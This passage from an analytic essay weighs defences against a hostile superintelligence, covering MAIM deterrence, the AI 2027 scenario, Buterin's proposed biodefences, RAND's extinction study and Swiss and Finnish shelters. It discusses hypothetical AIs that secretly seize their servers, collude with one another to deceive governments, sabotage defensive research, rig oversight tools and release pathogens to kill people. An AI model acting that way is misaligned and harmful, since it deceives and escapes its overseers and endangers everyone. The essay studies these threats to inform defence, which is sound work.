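The nuclear comparison is weakest on what an attack destroys. Bombing a city kills its residents, but a bombed AI project may have copies of its weights and code in another building. The attack would delay the project until its owner found more chips, and the rival would then have to attack again. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that MAIM may only postpone superintelligence. The delay could still be very valuable if governments used it to agree on inspections, but much less so if they used it to prepare better-protected projects.

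Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives cover to an attacker who sabotages them secretly. But a government that blames a disappointing model on bad luck does not learn that its rival is willing to attack. If it discovers the sabotage, it may retaliate, possibly against more than computers. The attacker also has to decide when a project has become dangerous, often from outside a building that runs both consumer services and training. That decision would be even harder if better software let developers do the same work with fewer chips in more places.

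The Russian and Ukrainian strikes are a discouraging precedent. Each country could reach the other's data centres, but this did not stop Russia from attacking in September or Ukraine from replying in October. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), citing Russia's defence ministry, reports another Russian strike on 2 December, against a data centre in Dnipro. The strikes are not a direct test of MAIM, because the two countries were already at war and neither was trying to prevent the other from building superintelligence. But they have given data-centre owners a reason to make their sites harder to destroy, which owners are supposed to avoid under MAIM. The Emirates are considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant sites for their AI project, The Times of Israel reports, and Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground, according to Tom's Hardware's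 *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

MAIM is also a theory about governments, which want to keep what they have. An AI outside anyone's control may not care about losing a data centre if its goals can survive elsewhere. People could still bomb the data centre, but that would be brute force rather than deterrence, and it would stop the AI only if it disabled enough of the machines the AI runs on.

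### When machines need fewer people

The bargaining model from the previous section shows how much depends on human labour. People and the AI again have even odds in a war over a prize worth 100, and war would cost unprotected people 30. Only the cost to the AI changes. The costs are illustrative.

| What the AI still needs from people | Cost of war to the AI | Range for people's share | Midpoint |
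|---|---|---|---|
| Power, repairs and chips | 40 | 20 to 90 | 55 |
| Chips only | 20 | 20 to 70 | 45 |
| Almost nothing | 5 | 20 to 55 | 37.5 |

People's minimum stays at 20 throughout because automation does not make them safer, but they lose the ability to demand more than that. In practice, their chance of winning would probably fall too, since robots that could run a power station could also help the AI fight.

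In the first row, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working too, so a threat to do so is not very credible unless the AI is indifferent to that outcome. If it relied on ten million engineers, miners and technicians, and on the farmers and others who supported them, it would have a reason to keep those people alive, but it could still threaten the billions whose work it did not need. The workers would have leverage only if enough of them could refuse to work at the same time, and the one-by-one surrenders in Shulman's scenario suggest how an AI might prevent that.

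People might not notice their leverage disappearing. In Shulman's central case, AI systems have secretly taken control of their own servers and appear to be working well. States that distrust each other approve automated factories and armies because they fear falling behind, and people build everything the AI systems need to do without them. Meanwhile, the systems have no reason to threaten anyone. Shulman therefore thinks centralised supply chains protect people mainly by giving them a chance to regulate AI before it reaches that stage. While people still make the chips, governments can decide who gets them and on what conditions.

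## The AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over protecting whole populations

In April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several co-authors released AI 2027, a forecast in the form of a story with two endings. In the "race" ending, people build everything an AI needs to operate without them, and the AI then kills them.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose best model seems to be working against it. A committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The model designs a successor that secretly serves the model's own goals. By mid-2028 the successor controls OpenBrain's computers, and the authorities almost always take its advice. By the end of that year, new factories in America and China are making a million robots a month. The leading Chinese AI is just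 as untrustworthy. The two systems arrange for their governments to replace them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1, and the public believes this ends an arms race. Meanwhile, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a very generous basic income.

In the scenario, Consensus-1 finds in mid-2030 that people are in the way of its factories, and it releases pathogens that spread unnoticed. Once almost everyone is infected, it triggers their effects, and most people die within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the brains of the dead and keep the copies for study or possible revival. These copies are a backup of a sort, but only Consensus-1 can restore them.

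Consensus-1 makes no demands before it attacks, so in Schelling's terms the attack is brute force. Better protection could not get people a better bargain, because Consensus-1 offers none, but it could still save lives and might deter the attack.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not mean every detail of AI 2027 literally. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) says his gut feeling is that events would be messier than the story, which they kept short and simple. He could imagine a drawn-out war instead of one clean strike. He also says his team did not expect AI to advance quite as fast as the scenario's title suggests.

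### Cleaner air, early warning and stronger immunity

The best-known criticism of the ending is *My response to AI 2027* by Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He objects that only one side in the story gets better technology. The leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the story cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

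Buterin starts with defences that engineers were already developing in 2025. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or inactivate airborne microbes before anybody breathes them in. With passive tests, people could learn within hours that they are infected. Other sensors could detect new genetic sequences, which ordinary PCR tests cannot do because they target known ones. He also wants treatments that strengthen the immune system in general and that local factories can make.

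He guesses that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would leave between 0.67 and 1 new case per case. Below 1, an outbreak dies out. At 0.67, each initial case leads to two more on average before the chain ends. At exactly 1, any smaller reduction would let the outbreak grow. Buterin gives the combined reduction as "perhaps 10-20x", and a 10-fold reduction would still let measles spread, with 1.2 to 1.8 new cases per case.

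The multiplication also assumes that the measures work independently, but they could easily prevent some of the same infections. A sick office worker who stays at home cannot infect colleagues, so the office filter prevents no further infections from that worker. If quarantine prevented only infections that clean air would have prevented anyway, the combined factor would be 4 × 1.5 = 6, and each measles case would still lead to two or three more.

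Adoption matters at least as much. Suppose that each measure applies to a share *a* of the occasions on which the disease would spread, and reduces spread on those occasions by a factor *f*. The fraction of spread that remains is

1 − a + a/f.

With 90% adoption of all three measures, this comes to 0.325 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.091, so the combined reduction is elevenfold instead of eighteenfold.

| Adoption of each measure | Combined reduction | New cases per measles case |
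|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 95% | 13.9 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

Buterin's claim that these measures would stop even measles therefore holds only if nearly everyone has them. Stopping a less contagious disease would require fewer people to have them. If one case normally led to three others, 80% adoption would reduce that number to about 0.4. However, the attacker in AI 2027 would presumably not choose a disease that is easy to stop, and Buterin makes his claim only about existing diseases.

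The factors of 4, 3 and 1.5 are also guesses, and he cites no trial of the three measures together. Shops sell air filters and ultraviolet lamps, but as of 2026 no country has installed the whole set in its homes, schools and trains. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone would do so in time. He pointed out that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast, preemptive defences. Buterin agrees that quick deployment looks unrealistic today, but he replies that the scenario is set in a world with far more capable technology, and that it is inconsistent to give all of it to the attacker.

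He goes further and imagines filters inside the nose and lungs, and a wearable device that makes and injects a treatment as soon as somebody identifies a new pathogen. He also suggests moving minds into robot bodies, with a continuously updated backup on Mars. He concedes that the disease measures would not stop tiny killer drones or mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). But he doubts that either could produce the sudden, complete victory in the story.

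### Deterring an attack that might partly fail

Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He still argues for the defences because an AI in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could even partly fail. To deter such an AI, the defences would have to do much less than protect everyone.

Some illustrative figures make the claim easier to test. Suppose an AI's present position is worth 80 to it, a clean victory would be worth 100, and a failed attack would leave it with 40 after a long war. If *s* is the chance of a clean victory, attacking is the better choice only when

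100s + 40(1 − s) > 80,

which requires *s* to be above two thirds. If its present position were worth 95, *s* would have to be above about 92%. An AI that is already doing very well therefore needs to be very sure of itself.

But the deterrent depends on a failed attack leaving the AI with only 40. If the survivors were too weak to do much damage, a failed attack might still leave it with 85, and it would do better to attack whatever its chance of success. It would also have more reason to attack if it expected people to discover its plans and shut it down, because its present position would then be worth less. Filters and lamps save lives, but they make a failed attack worse for the AI only if the people they save can fight back.

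An AI can also wait. Consensus-1 delays its betrayal unusually long because it cares a lot about success and is getting stronger. Defences that made an attack too risky in 2028 might only postpone it to 2030, unless they improved as quickly as the AI did. Buterin would still count a delay as a gain, since he thinks superintelligent AI is less dangerous the later it arrives.

### Keeping the defences out of the attacker's hands

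None of this works if the AI controls the sensors. Buterin therefore wants local authorities to run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, using systems that are not all controlled by the same AI. He worries that governments will get lazy and buy everything from one supplier. For the defences to work, Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once, or to control the news so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

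Buterin believes that defenders of computer systems will eventually have the advantage, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He expects some flaws to remain where programmers misjudge what people want, or where security matters little and nobody spends much on it. He thinks neither reason should apply to software that keeps people alive. He admits that he is more optimistic than many security experts, who think a determined attacker will always find a way in. But he adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies could not write secure code, superintelligence would be less impressive than AI 2027 assumes.

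He proposes countering persuasion with an AI on each person's own device that is loyal to that person and warns them about manipulation. This AI could be somewhat weaker than the one doing the persuading. Because it would take too long for everyone to adopt it, he suggests starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

### Who builds the defences?

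Most of these proposals need a capable AI that people can trust, and there isn't one in the race ending. Kokotajlo replies that nobody in that story learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI could sabotage them. He agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack quickly enough, but he expects that the leading companies will have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business, leaving nobody independent to build one.

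The researcher Abram Demski objects that people would depend on AI systems for defences against those same systems. The systems could fail to invent a device that would prevent a takeover, or produce a bad version of it. He also doubts that having more companies would help much, because even hundreds of them would train their models with similar methods on similar data. A flaw in the training would then affect all the models, so ten companies would provide much closer to one chance of a trustworthy AI than to ten.

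Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought that an AI would have trouble withholding good defences without being detected. OpenBrain's staff could ask an early model for its fifty best ideas and have human experts write their own fifty. If the experts had a great idea that the model had missed, the staff would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Davidson thought OpenBrain probably would not go to so much trouble. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could produce plenty of useful defensive projects while neglecting the few that threatened it, and that people would disagree about whether this was suspicious. Lukas Finnveden argued that the AI would find this much harder if the whole company was pressing for the defences. Kokotajlo agreed that this would differ from the situation he had imagined, in which managers trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried.

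They also disagreed about how much a head start matters. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the leader could think of an attack that the follower had missed. In the story, the leading AI collective gets through the equivalent of a century in six months. Davidson replied that taking over the world and rolling out physical infrastructure would each take years, so a six-month delay seemed fine to him. Both could be right, depending on the defence. A six-month lead in finding software flaws might be decisive, but starting a three-year ventilation project six months late delays its completion by only six months.

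Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other. At least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making one would set a company back by more than three months.

He then asked Buterin to write a rival scenario, running to about 2035, in which the defences succeed, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the tools and when. The challenge is fair because a list of inventions leaves out the order in which they have to arrive.

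### Would the AI systems combine against people?

Finnveden thinks that if there were several superintelligent AI systems, all misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Even having separate systems run separate armies might not prevent this. Davidson asked why none of them would prefer a deal with people, since it would take only one system to betray the others' plans.

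A commenter called GideonF gave an example with three such systems. One of them could take a third of the future alongside the other two, or it could help people defeat them in exchange for 80%, leaving people with a fifth. If both plans were equally likely to succeed, and the system trusted the other two to share, it should help people if it thought they were more than 42% likely to keep their side of the deal (0.333 ÷ 0.8). Finnveden thought that anyone whose argument relied on a concession of that size should say so openly.

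Davidson believes people have some advantages as partners. They can use courts and laws to make promises they intend to keep, while AI systems planning an illegal takeover have already shown that they lie. He compares these systems to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after winning. A system that gets less and less from extra resources might also settle for fairly little in return. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought any such deal would be fake, because people could neither check nor enforce it, and the AI would rig any checking tools it gave them.

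Finnveden favours trying to make deals but does not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a generous offer, even if one would work. The AI systems could also each keep some power over the others afterwards, so they would not need to trust anyone's promises. Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, but that people might well not be. In Shulman's scenario, the AI divides people, and governments surrender one by one. Davidson hopes that people could divide AI systems in the same way, but they would have to act first and make a promise that a much cleverer system would believe.

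### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examines whether an AI could kill everyone, and sets aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. A scenario counted only if everyone died, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough.

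They found no plausible way to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads, but that is too few to hit everyone in such a large and spread-out population, or to irradiate all the world's farmland. The resulting fires would also put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would survive and could rebuild.

The team considered a pandemic more dangerous. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger. The researchers could not tell whether this was likely but could not rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*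 (2025).

The clearest threat RAND found was from climate change. Ordinary carbon emissions would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND treated this as a possible disproof of its hypothesis, but could not say what an AI would add to the danger. None of the measures on Buterin's list would help, although inspections of chemical plants might.

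RAND concluded that to succeed in any of these scenarios, an AI would have to aim for human extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. An AI that still relied on human technicians, as today's systems do, would lose its power supply partway through. Consensus-1 meets all four conditions, with robots to maintain it. RAND also notes that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

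Vermeer is sceptical of attempts to put a probability on these risks. More than a year later, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a journalist's survey of the debate, also found no scientific way to determine the odds. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. He opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

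The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND had tried to guess the plans of something much cleverer than its researchers. Demski makes much the same objection to Buterin, arguing that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of. One reader of the Observatory's article asked for a concrete example and argued that even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools. The Observatory's objection weakens any claim that people are safe, but it is little help to a government choosing between filters and chemical inspections, because it applies equally to every defence.

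### Fifty attackers and 5,000 defenders

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, expects people to keep the upper hand if they and their trustworthy AI systems control nearly all the computing power. He presents this as an important and disputed claim in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). In the discussion under it, he compares the balance of power to that between the United States and North Korea, rather than the United States and Russia. His view resembles Christiano's premise that people with 99% of the resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

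Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with the example of mirror bacteria. He thought a fairly small group of experts bent on harm could in principle kill most people. Barak said he was not a biologist, but that attackers could not have an infinite advantage. He thought 5,000 experts preparing defences would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible. He also expected each further step towards killing everyone to be much harder than the last, with killing 99% of people perhaps ten times harder than killing 90%.

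Greenblatt agreed that the advantage was finite, but thought that defenders might need to outnumber attackers by well over 100 to 1 during some stage of technological development. In his example, even 5,000 experts might not keep deaths below 30%. He thought the step from 90% to 99% was closer to twice as hard than to ten times as hard. Barak had suggested that a government could keep people at home for months and hand out gas masks while scientists looked for a solution. Greenblatt thought this would not help much against mirror bacteria, because they might also kill crops. Another participant doubted that anyone could build such bacteria, and expected people to find countermeasures if somebody did. Neither Barak nor Greenblatt offered measurements, so their ratios are mostly evidence of how much two informed people disagree.

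A different participant pointed out that a defence can be possible in principle and still be beyond the society that needs it. No law of physics prevents people from deflecting an asteroid, but the people of 1825 could not have done it. There may also be several dangerous technologies arriving within a few years, and people have to survive all of them. If there were ten, and people had an independent 95% chance of coping with each, their chance of coping with all ten would be

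0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

Hunting down attackers could protect against several of these dangers at once, which is one reason to prefer it to a separate defence for each. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead, protecting potential victims directly, because a powerful AI could take over any central system for finding attackers. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is feasible. But he says societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody can live in body armour, and he thinks superintelligence is similar. He considers it essential that the most powerful AI systems at any time are trustworthy.

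### Surviving without any say

An AI could take control of the world and leave many people alive. The Existential Risk Observatory cites Rotterdam in 1940, where it says German bombing killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered, or roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. This ratio understates the force needed, because the German army had already invaded and was winning. But the Observatory is arguing that RAND set its threshold too high. Once an AI is in control, it can kill everyone later, by any method and at any pace.

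Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion from the arithmetic of growth. Suppose an AI starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and its opponents have the other 99.9%. If it destroys 99.95% of what they have, they are left with

99.9% × 0.0005 ≈ 0.05%,

about half as much as the AI. The AI could then grow faster than its opponents and become the dominant power. Four million people might be alive at that point, if deaths were in proportion. RAND would not count this as extinction, yet those people would have lost nearly all their influence over what happened next.

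Kokotajlo makes the same distinction about Buterin's defences. He agrees that they might prevent a sudden, total defeat, but he does not think they would win a war. Even if France had a power grid and networks that no AI could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots from the American and Chinese factories.

People in hiding would be in a weaker position than France. A commenter called Viliam argues that well-prepared survivalists would make up less than 1% of the population, and that an AI could list them in advance. Survivors in a bunker would reveal themselves as soon as they tried to build anything that mattered. If they stayed quiet underground for decades, he thinks the AI would have no reason to care.

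The chances of people in hiding would depend on how long the AI kept looking. Suppose 1,000 groups are hiding separately and each has a 5% chance of being found each year. After 50 years, about 77 groups would be left (1,000 × 0.95⁵⁰). If the yearly chance were 20%, the expected number would be about 0.01, so almost certainly none would remain. An AI with cheap drones could keep searching for 50 years, while the people in hiding would have to grow food and raise children the whole time without attracting attention. RAND's isolated communities could survive a disease that nobody deliberately brought to them, but they would have little protection against an enemy who kept searching.

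## Shelters for everyone: Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland and Finland have already built shelters for most of their residents, where people can sit out an attack for hours, days or weeks. (Sealed habitats are meant for longer stays and far fewer people.) Most of the shelters are reinforced rooms under houses, flats and offices. In peacetime their owners use them as storerooms, wine cellars or party rooms.

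### The Swiss rule of one place per resident

Swiss voters approved a constitutional article on civil protection in 1959, according to Swissinfo's *Truth or tale*, and a 1963 law required a shelter in every new home. Today, anyone who constructs a residential building with 38 or more rooms must normally include a shelter if the municipality has too few shelter places. Other builders pay a fee towards public shelters and repairs.

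The government tightened these rules from January 2026. The fee per place rose from between 400 and 800 francs to 1,400, according to the defence ministry's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (VBS, 2025). Cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, can also demand shelters under smaller buildings where there are too few places.

An audit by VBS counted 9.3 million places for 8.7 million residents in 2022, or 107 places for every 100 people. But coverage varies by canton. Bern has places for 107% of its residents and Geneva for only 76%, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running*. People in Geneva can't rely on spare places in Bern, because they are supposed to reach a shelter on foot within 30 minutes. The plans count only permanent residents, so tourists would get a place only if one were free.

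Independent engineers priced shelters of 25 to 200 places for the government and found that a place costs on average 1,400 francs more than the same area of ordinary cellar. At that price, building all the places again would cost

9.3 million × 1,400 francs ≈ 13 billion francs.

Daniel Jordi, vice director of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, spreads the 1,400 francs over six decades, or about 23 francs per person per year. This excludes the cost of replacing the fans and filters, which wear out sooner than the concrete.

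### Dangers that pass and dangers that stay

A Swiss shelter is a reinforced concrete box with an armoured door and an escape tunnel in case the building above collapses. A fan draws in air through a valve that protects against blast. If there is fallout, poison gas or a biological agent outside, the occupants can add a gas filter. The fan keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so unfiltered air cannot seep in.

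*Dachstrategie Schutzbauten* (2025), from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), gives the minimum standard. A shelter has to withstand a nuclear explosion at the distance where the blast has weakened to about 1 bar, equivalent to ten tonnes on every square metre. That distance grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so a bomb eight times as powerful produces the same pressure twice as far away and threatens shelters across four times the area.

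BABS expects the shelters to protect people very well against near misses and flying debris, but only partially against a direct hit by a large conventional weapon. Jordi told Swissinfo that if somebody was determined to kill civilians in a shelter, "it might work". In the terms used earlier, the shelters protect much better against side effects than against deliberate pursuit.

Swissinfo gives 14 days as the longest stay for which engineers generally design the shelters, based on how quickly radioactivity fades after a nuclear explosion. By a common rule of thumb, the radiation from fallout is proportional to *t*^−1.2, where *t* is the time since the explosion. Two weeks is 336 hours, so by then the radiation has dropped to

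336^−1.2 ≈ 0.0009,

or about a thousandth of its level after one hour. Waiting works well against fallout because the danger fades without anybody doing anything about it.

Waiting in a shelter works much less well against a danger that lasts. BABS plans for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days, although it considers weeks technically possible (*Shelters for the population*). The government advises households to store a week's food and nine litres of water per person, which would last three days at three litres a day. A collapse of farming would go on for months after the food ran out, and an occupying army could wait outside.

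A shelter's filter can keep out germs, but people have to enter before they are infected. In AI 2027, the pathogens spread unnoticed until almost everyone carries them. People who took shelter at that point would bring the disease into rooms that allow as little as one square metre per person. Even if people were warned in time, an epidemic could last far longer than they could stay inside.

Missiles and drones create a different problem, because they can arrive within minutes. BABS studied the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and noticed that people in cities under occasional attack still go to work. About 29% of Swiss residents commute to another municipality, where they have no assigned shelter. Even people who work close to home may not reach their shelter in time, especially in large cities. BABS therefore wants to adapt stations, garages and tunnels as additional shelters. These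 would protect against blast and splinters but would have no gas filters.

### Finland's shelters and their condition

Finland made shelters compulsory under apartment blocks and office buildings in the 1950s, according to Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government counted 50,500 shelters, with places for 4.8 million of the country's 5.5 million people. *Civil defence shelters must be up to par during crisis* (2022), from the Finnish standards body SFS, had given the usual figure of about 54,000. Finnish shelters protect against much the same dangers as Swiss ones, including explosions, collapsing buildings, harmful gases and fallout.

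The Finnish Ministry of the Interior (2023) also examined the records of 245 inspections. In 91% of cases the shelter met the criteria for conventional weapons, but only 83% met those for gas and radiation. If large and small shelters are in equally good repair, the places that would protect against gas and radiation number about

4.8 million × 0.83 ≈ 4.0 million,

enough for 72% of the population instead of 87%. With a random sample of 245, the 83% could be off by about five percentage points either way.

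Finnish law allows 72 hours to get a shelter ready, but some repairs, such as fixing a sewer valve, would take longer. The ministry blames poor maintenance on a lack of knowledge and motivation. The person in charge of a shelter is often an outside property manager who may look after several buildings. Still, the ministry found that even long-neglected shelters could usually be made to work with reasonable effort, as long as the repairs didn't all have to happen at once.

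| | Switzerland | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters | about 370,000 | about 50,500 |
| Places per 100 residents | 107 | 87 |
| Time allowed to prepare a shelter | 5 days | 72 hours |
| Inspections | at least every 10 years | at least every 10 years |
| Condition | no reliable national figures | 91% adequate for conventional weapons, 83% for gas and radiation |

The Swiss entry in the last row needs explanation. In October 2025 BABS described the country's shelters as technically in good condition. But that July VBS had acknowledged that BABS had no reliable figures on their age or condition, so it is hard to know how reliable the description is.

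The concrete should last 80 to 100 years, but most of the equipment lasts only 40, and some shelters are already older than 40. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a sealed gas filter whether it still works. The new rules therefore require owners to replace nearly all the equipment once an inspection finds that it is 40 years old. Inspections happen every ten years, and owners then have five years to do the work, so some old filters could remain in place until about 2040. Many public shelters also lack the bunks and toilets that the new rules require. During an inspection in the village of Bercher, an officer could not close the armoured door, according to Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024).

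The cantons had collected about 880 million francs in fees by the end of 2022. That is only about 95 francs for each existing shelter place, and some respondents to a government consultation doubted that it would cover the repairs. Another 220 million francs, often mentioned in news reports, is for about 200 command posts and civil defence bases, not for the population's shelters. The protected hospitals are in a worse state after long neglect. In November 2026, *Marode Bunker* (Crucitti, 2026) reported that the government was planning new protected hospitals for up to 1.5 billion francs.

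### Evidence from wars

BABS expects shelters to reduce deaths and injuries, and therefore the workload of rescuers and hospitals, because of how they are built. Evidence from casualties is scarcer, but one example comes from Nagasaki, where a few hundred people were in tunnels dug into the hillsides when the atomic bomb exploded in 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported in 1946 that those well inside the tunnels had survived, even close to the explosion.

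Recent missile wars seem to offer better comparisons, but they are hard to interpret. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about thirty people there. Israel has required reinforced rooms in new homes since the early 1990s, but interceptors destroyed most of the missiles, so we can't infer from the low death toll how many lives the rooms saved. The rooms also did not protect everyone who reached them, since a direct hit in the city of Petah Tikva killed people inside one.

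A better test would compare people who were inside shelters with people who were outside. To do that, researchers need to know where the survivors were as well as where the dead were. Imagine an attack that kills 30 people, 27 of them outside shelters. If 90% of the population was inside at the time, the risk outside was

(27 ÷ 10) ÷ (3 ÷ 90) = 81

times as high. If only half the population was inside, it was nine times as high. The list of victims is identical in both cases.

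Even accurate counts could make shelters look more useful than they are. Homes with safe rooms tend to be newer and stronger, so their residents might have been safer anyway. People who cannot reach a shelter are often old or ill, and so more likely to die of an injury. But governments build more shelters where they expect more attacks, which can make shelters look less useful than they are.

None of this shows much about how shelters would hold up against an enemy who aims at them. In February 1991, two American bombs penetrated the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed more than 400 civilians. The American military said it had believed the building was a command centre. An attacker who wanted to kill the occupants could bomb one shelter after another in the same way.

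Fairly simple engineering and examples both strongly support the claim that shelters reduce deaths from blast and debris. But estimates of how many lives they would save in a particular war are much less reliable.

### The Cold War dispute

During the Cold War, the main argument over civil defence was whether protecting people would make nuclear war more likely. In a message to Congress in May 1961, President Kennedy asked for much more money for fallout shelters. He accepted that shelters could not deter an attack, since only the ability to strike back could. He wanted them as insurance against an irrational leader, a miscalculation or an accident.

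In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn argued that a country that lost 20 million people could recover much sooner than one that lost 160 million, and that preparations could affect which of these happened. He also thought civil defence would help a government resist blackmail. If the Soviet Union could move its people out of the cities during a crisis and the United States could not, American leaders would be under great pressure to give way. An American promise to fight for Europe would also be hard to believe if keeping it meant the death of most Americans.

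Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made an opposing argument about missile defences in a speech in September 1967. He said that if the United States built a heavy defence against Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out. Both countries would spend a great deal of money without becoming safer.

Critics of civil defence had a further worry, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose that a government would gain *g* by striking first and would lose *L* in the retaliation, and that civil defence removes a share *s* of that loss. Striking first pays when

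*g* > (1 − *s*)*L*.

If *g* is 10 and *L* is 40, civil defence has to prevent more than 75% of the losses before a first strike looks worthwhile. Shelters that prevent half of the losses would save many lives without making an attack attractive. But an enemy cannot easily measure *s*, and if it suspects that *s* is 80%, it may strike first.

The American and Soviet governments wrote McNamara's reasoning into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They stated in the preamble that limits on missile defences would help to slow the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a group of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one area each. Most of their citizens remained exposed to the other side's missiles, much like Schelling's exchanged hostages.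 The treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002, placed no limits on shelters.

Because the treaty did not cover shelters, one side could still protect its people better than the other. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, warned in a 1976 article, *Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente*, that Soviet civil defence would leave the United States with fewer hostages, while the Soviet Union could still hold Americans hostage. He proposed restoring the balance, which the United States could do because the Soviet Union also had a population.

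This dispute mostly does not apply to Switzerland and Finland. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so nobody could mistake their shelters for preparations to launch a nuclear first strike. Finland has had nuclear-armed allies since it joined NATO in 2023, but Finnish shelters would not protect people in Washington or Paris from retaliation.

### When one side has no population

An AI with no population has nobody to leave exposed in exchange. If people gave up their shelters to reassure it, they would become easier to threaten and the AI would be no easier to deter. The argument for mutual vulnerability behind the 1972 treaty therefore fails here, and Kahn's argument about blackmail gets stronger. People could still threaten the machines the AI runs on, but that doesn't require leaving their own cities unprotected.

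Shelters do not remove the worry about a first strike, though. Human vulnerability gives an AI some assurance that people will not try to destroy it, because they would suffer in the retaliation. Good shelters weaken that assurance. An AI that saw people preparing to go underground might conclude that they were about to attack its data centres, and act before they had finished.

Switzerland allows five days to get its shelters ready, which would be dangerous in such a crisis. Nobody could hide an order to clear out 370,000 shelters, and the AI would know that most people were still unprotected. Shelters that were always ready would avoid giving this signal and would be far more useful against a surprise attack, but their owners could no longer store wine in them.

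McNamara's point about wasted spending also applies to an AI, since it doesn't depend on the enemy having a population. Shelters weaken the threats they can withstand, so a clever enemy would choose a different one. An AI would not need to build more bombs to overcome 13 billion francs' worth of concrete if it could threaten people with a slow epidemic or the loss of their harvests. This is a reason to combine shelters with disease surveillance and food stocks, rather than to leave people without them.

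In a war between two human factions armed with AI, both sides would still have people to lose, so the Cold War dispute would apply with little change. The safest civil defence would be good enough to save many lives but not so good that either government expected to get through a war almost unharmed. The Swiss and Finnish shelters probably already fit that description.

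## Refuges for a surviving few: islands and sealed habitats

A refuge is meant to keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe so they can rebuild afterwards. It may hold only a hundred or so people, perhaps for decades, whereas the Swiss and Finnish shelters hold millions for days or weeks. This makes a refuge a very expensive way to save lives, and its supporters mostly defend it by citing the future generations who would never live if humanity died out.

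### The disasters in which a refuge matters

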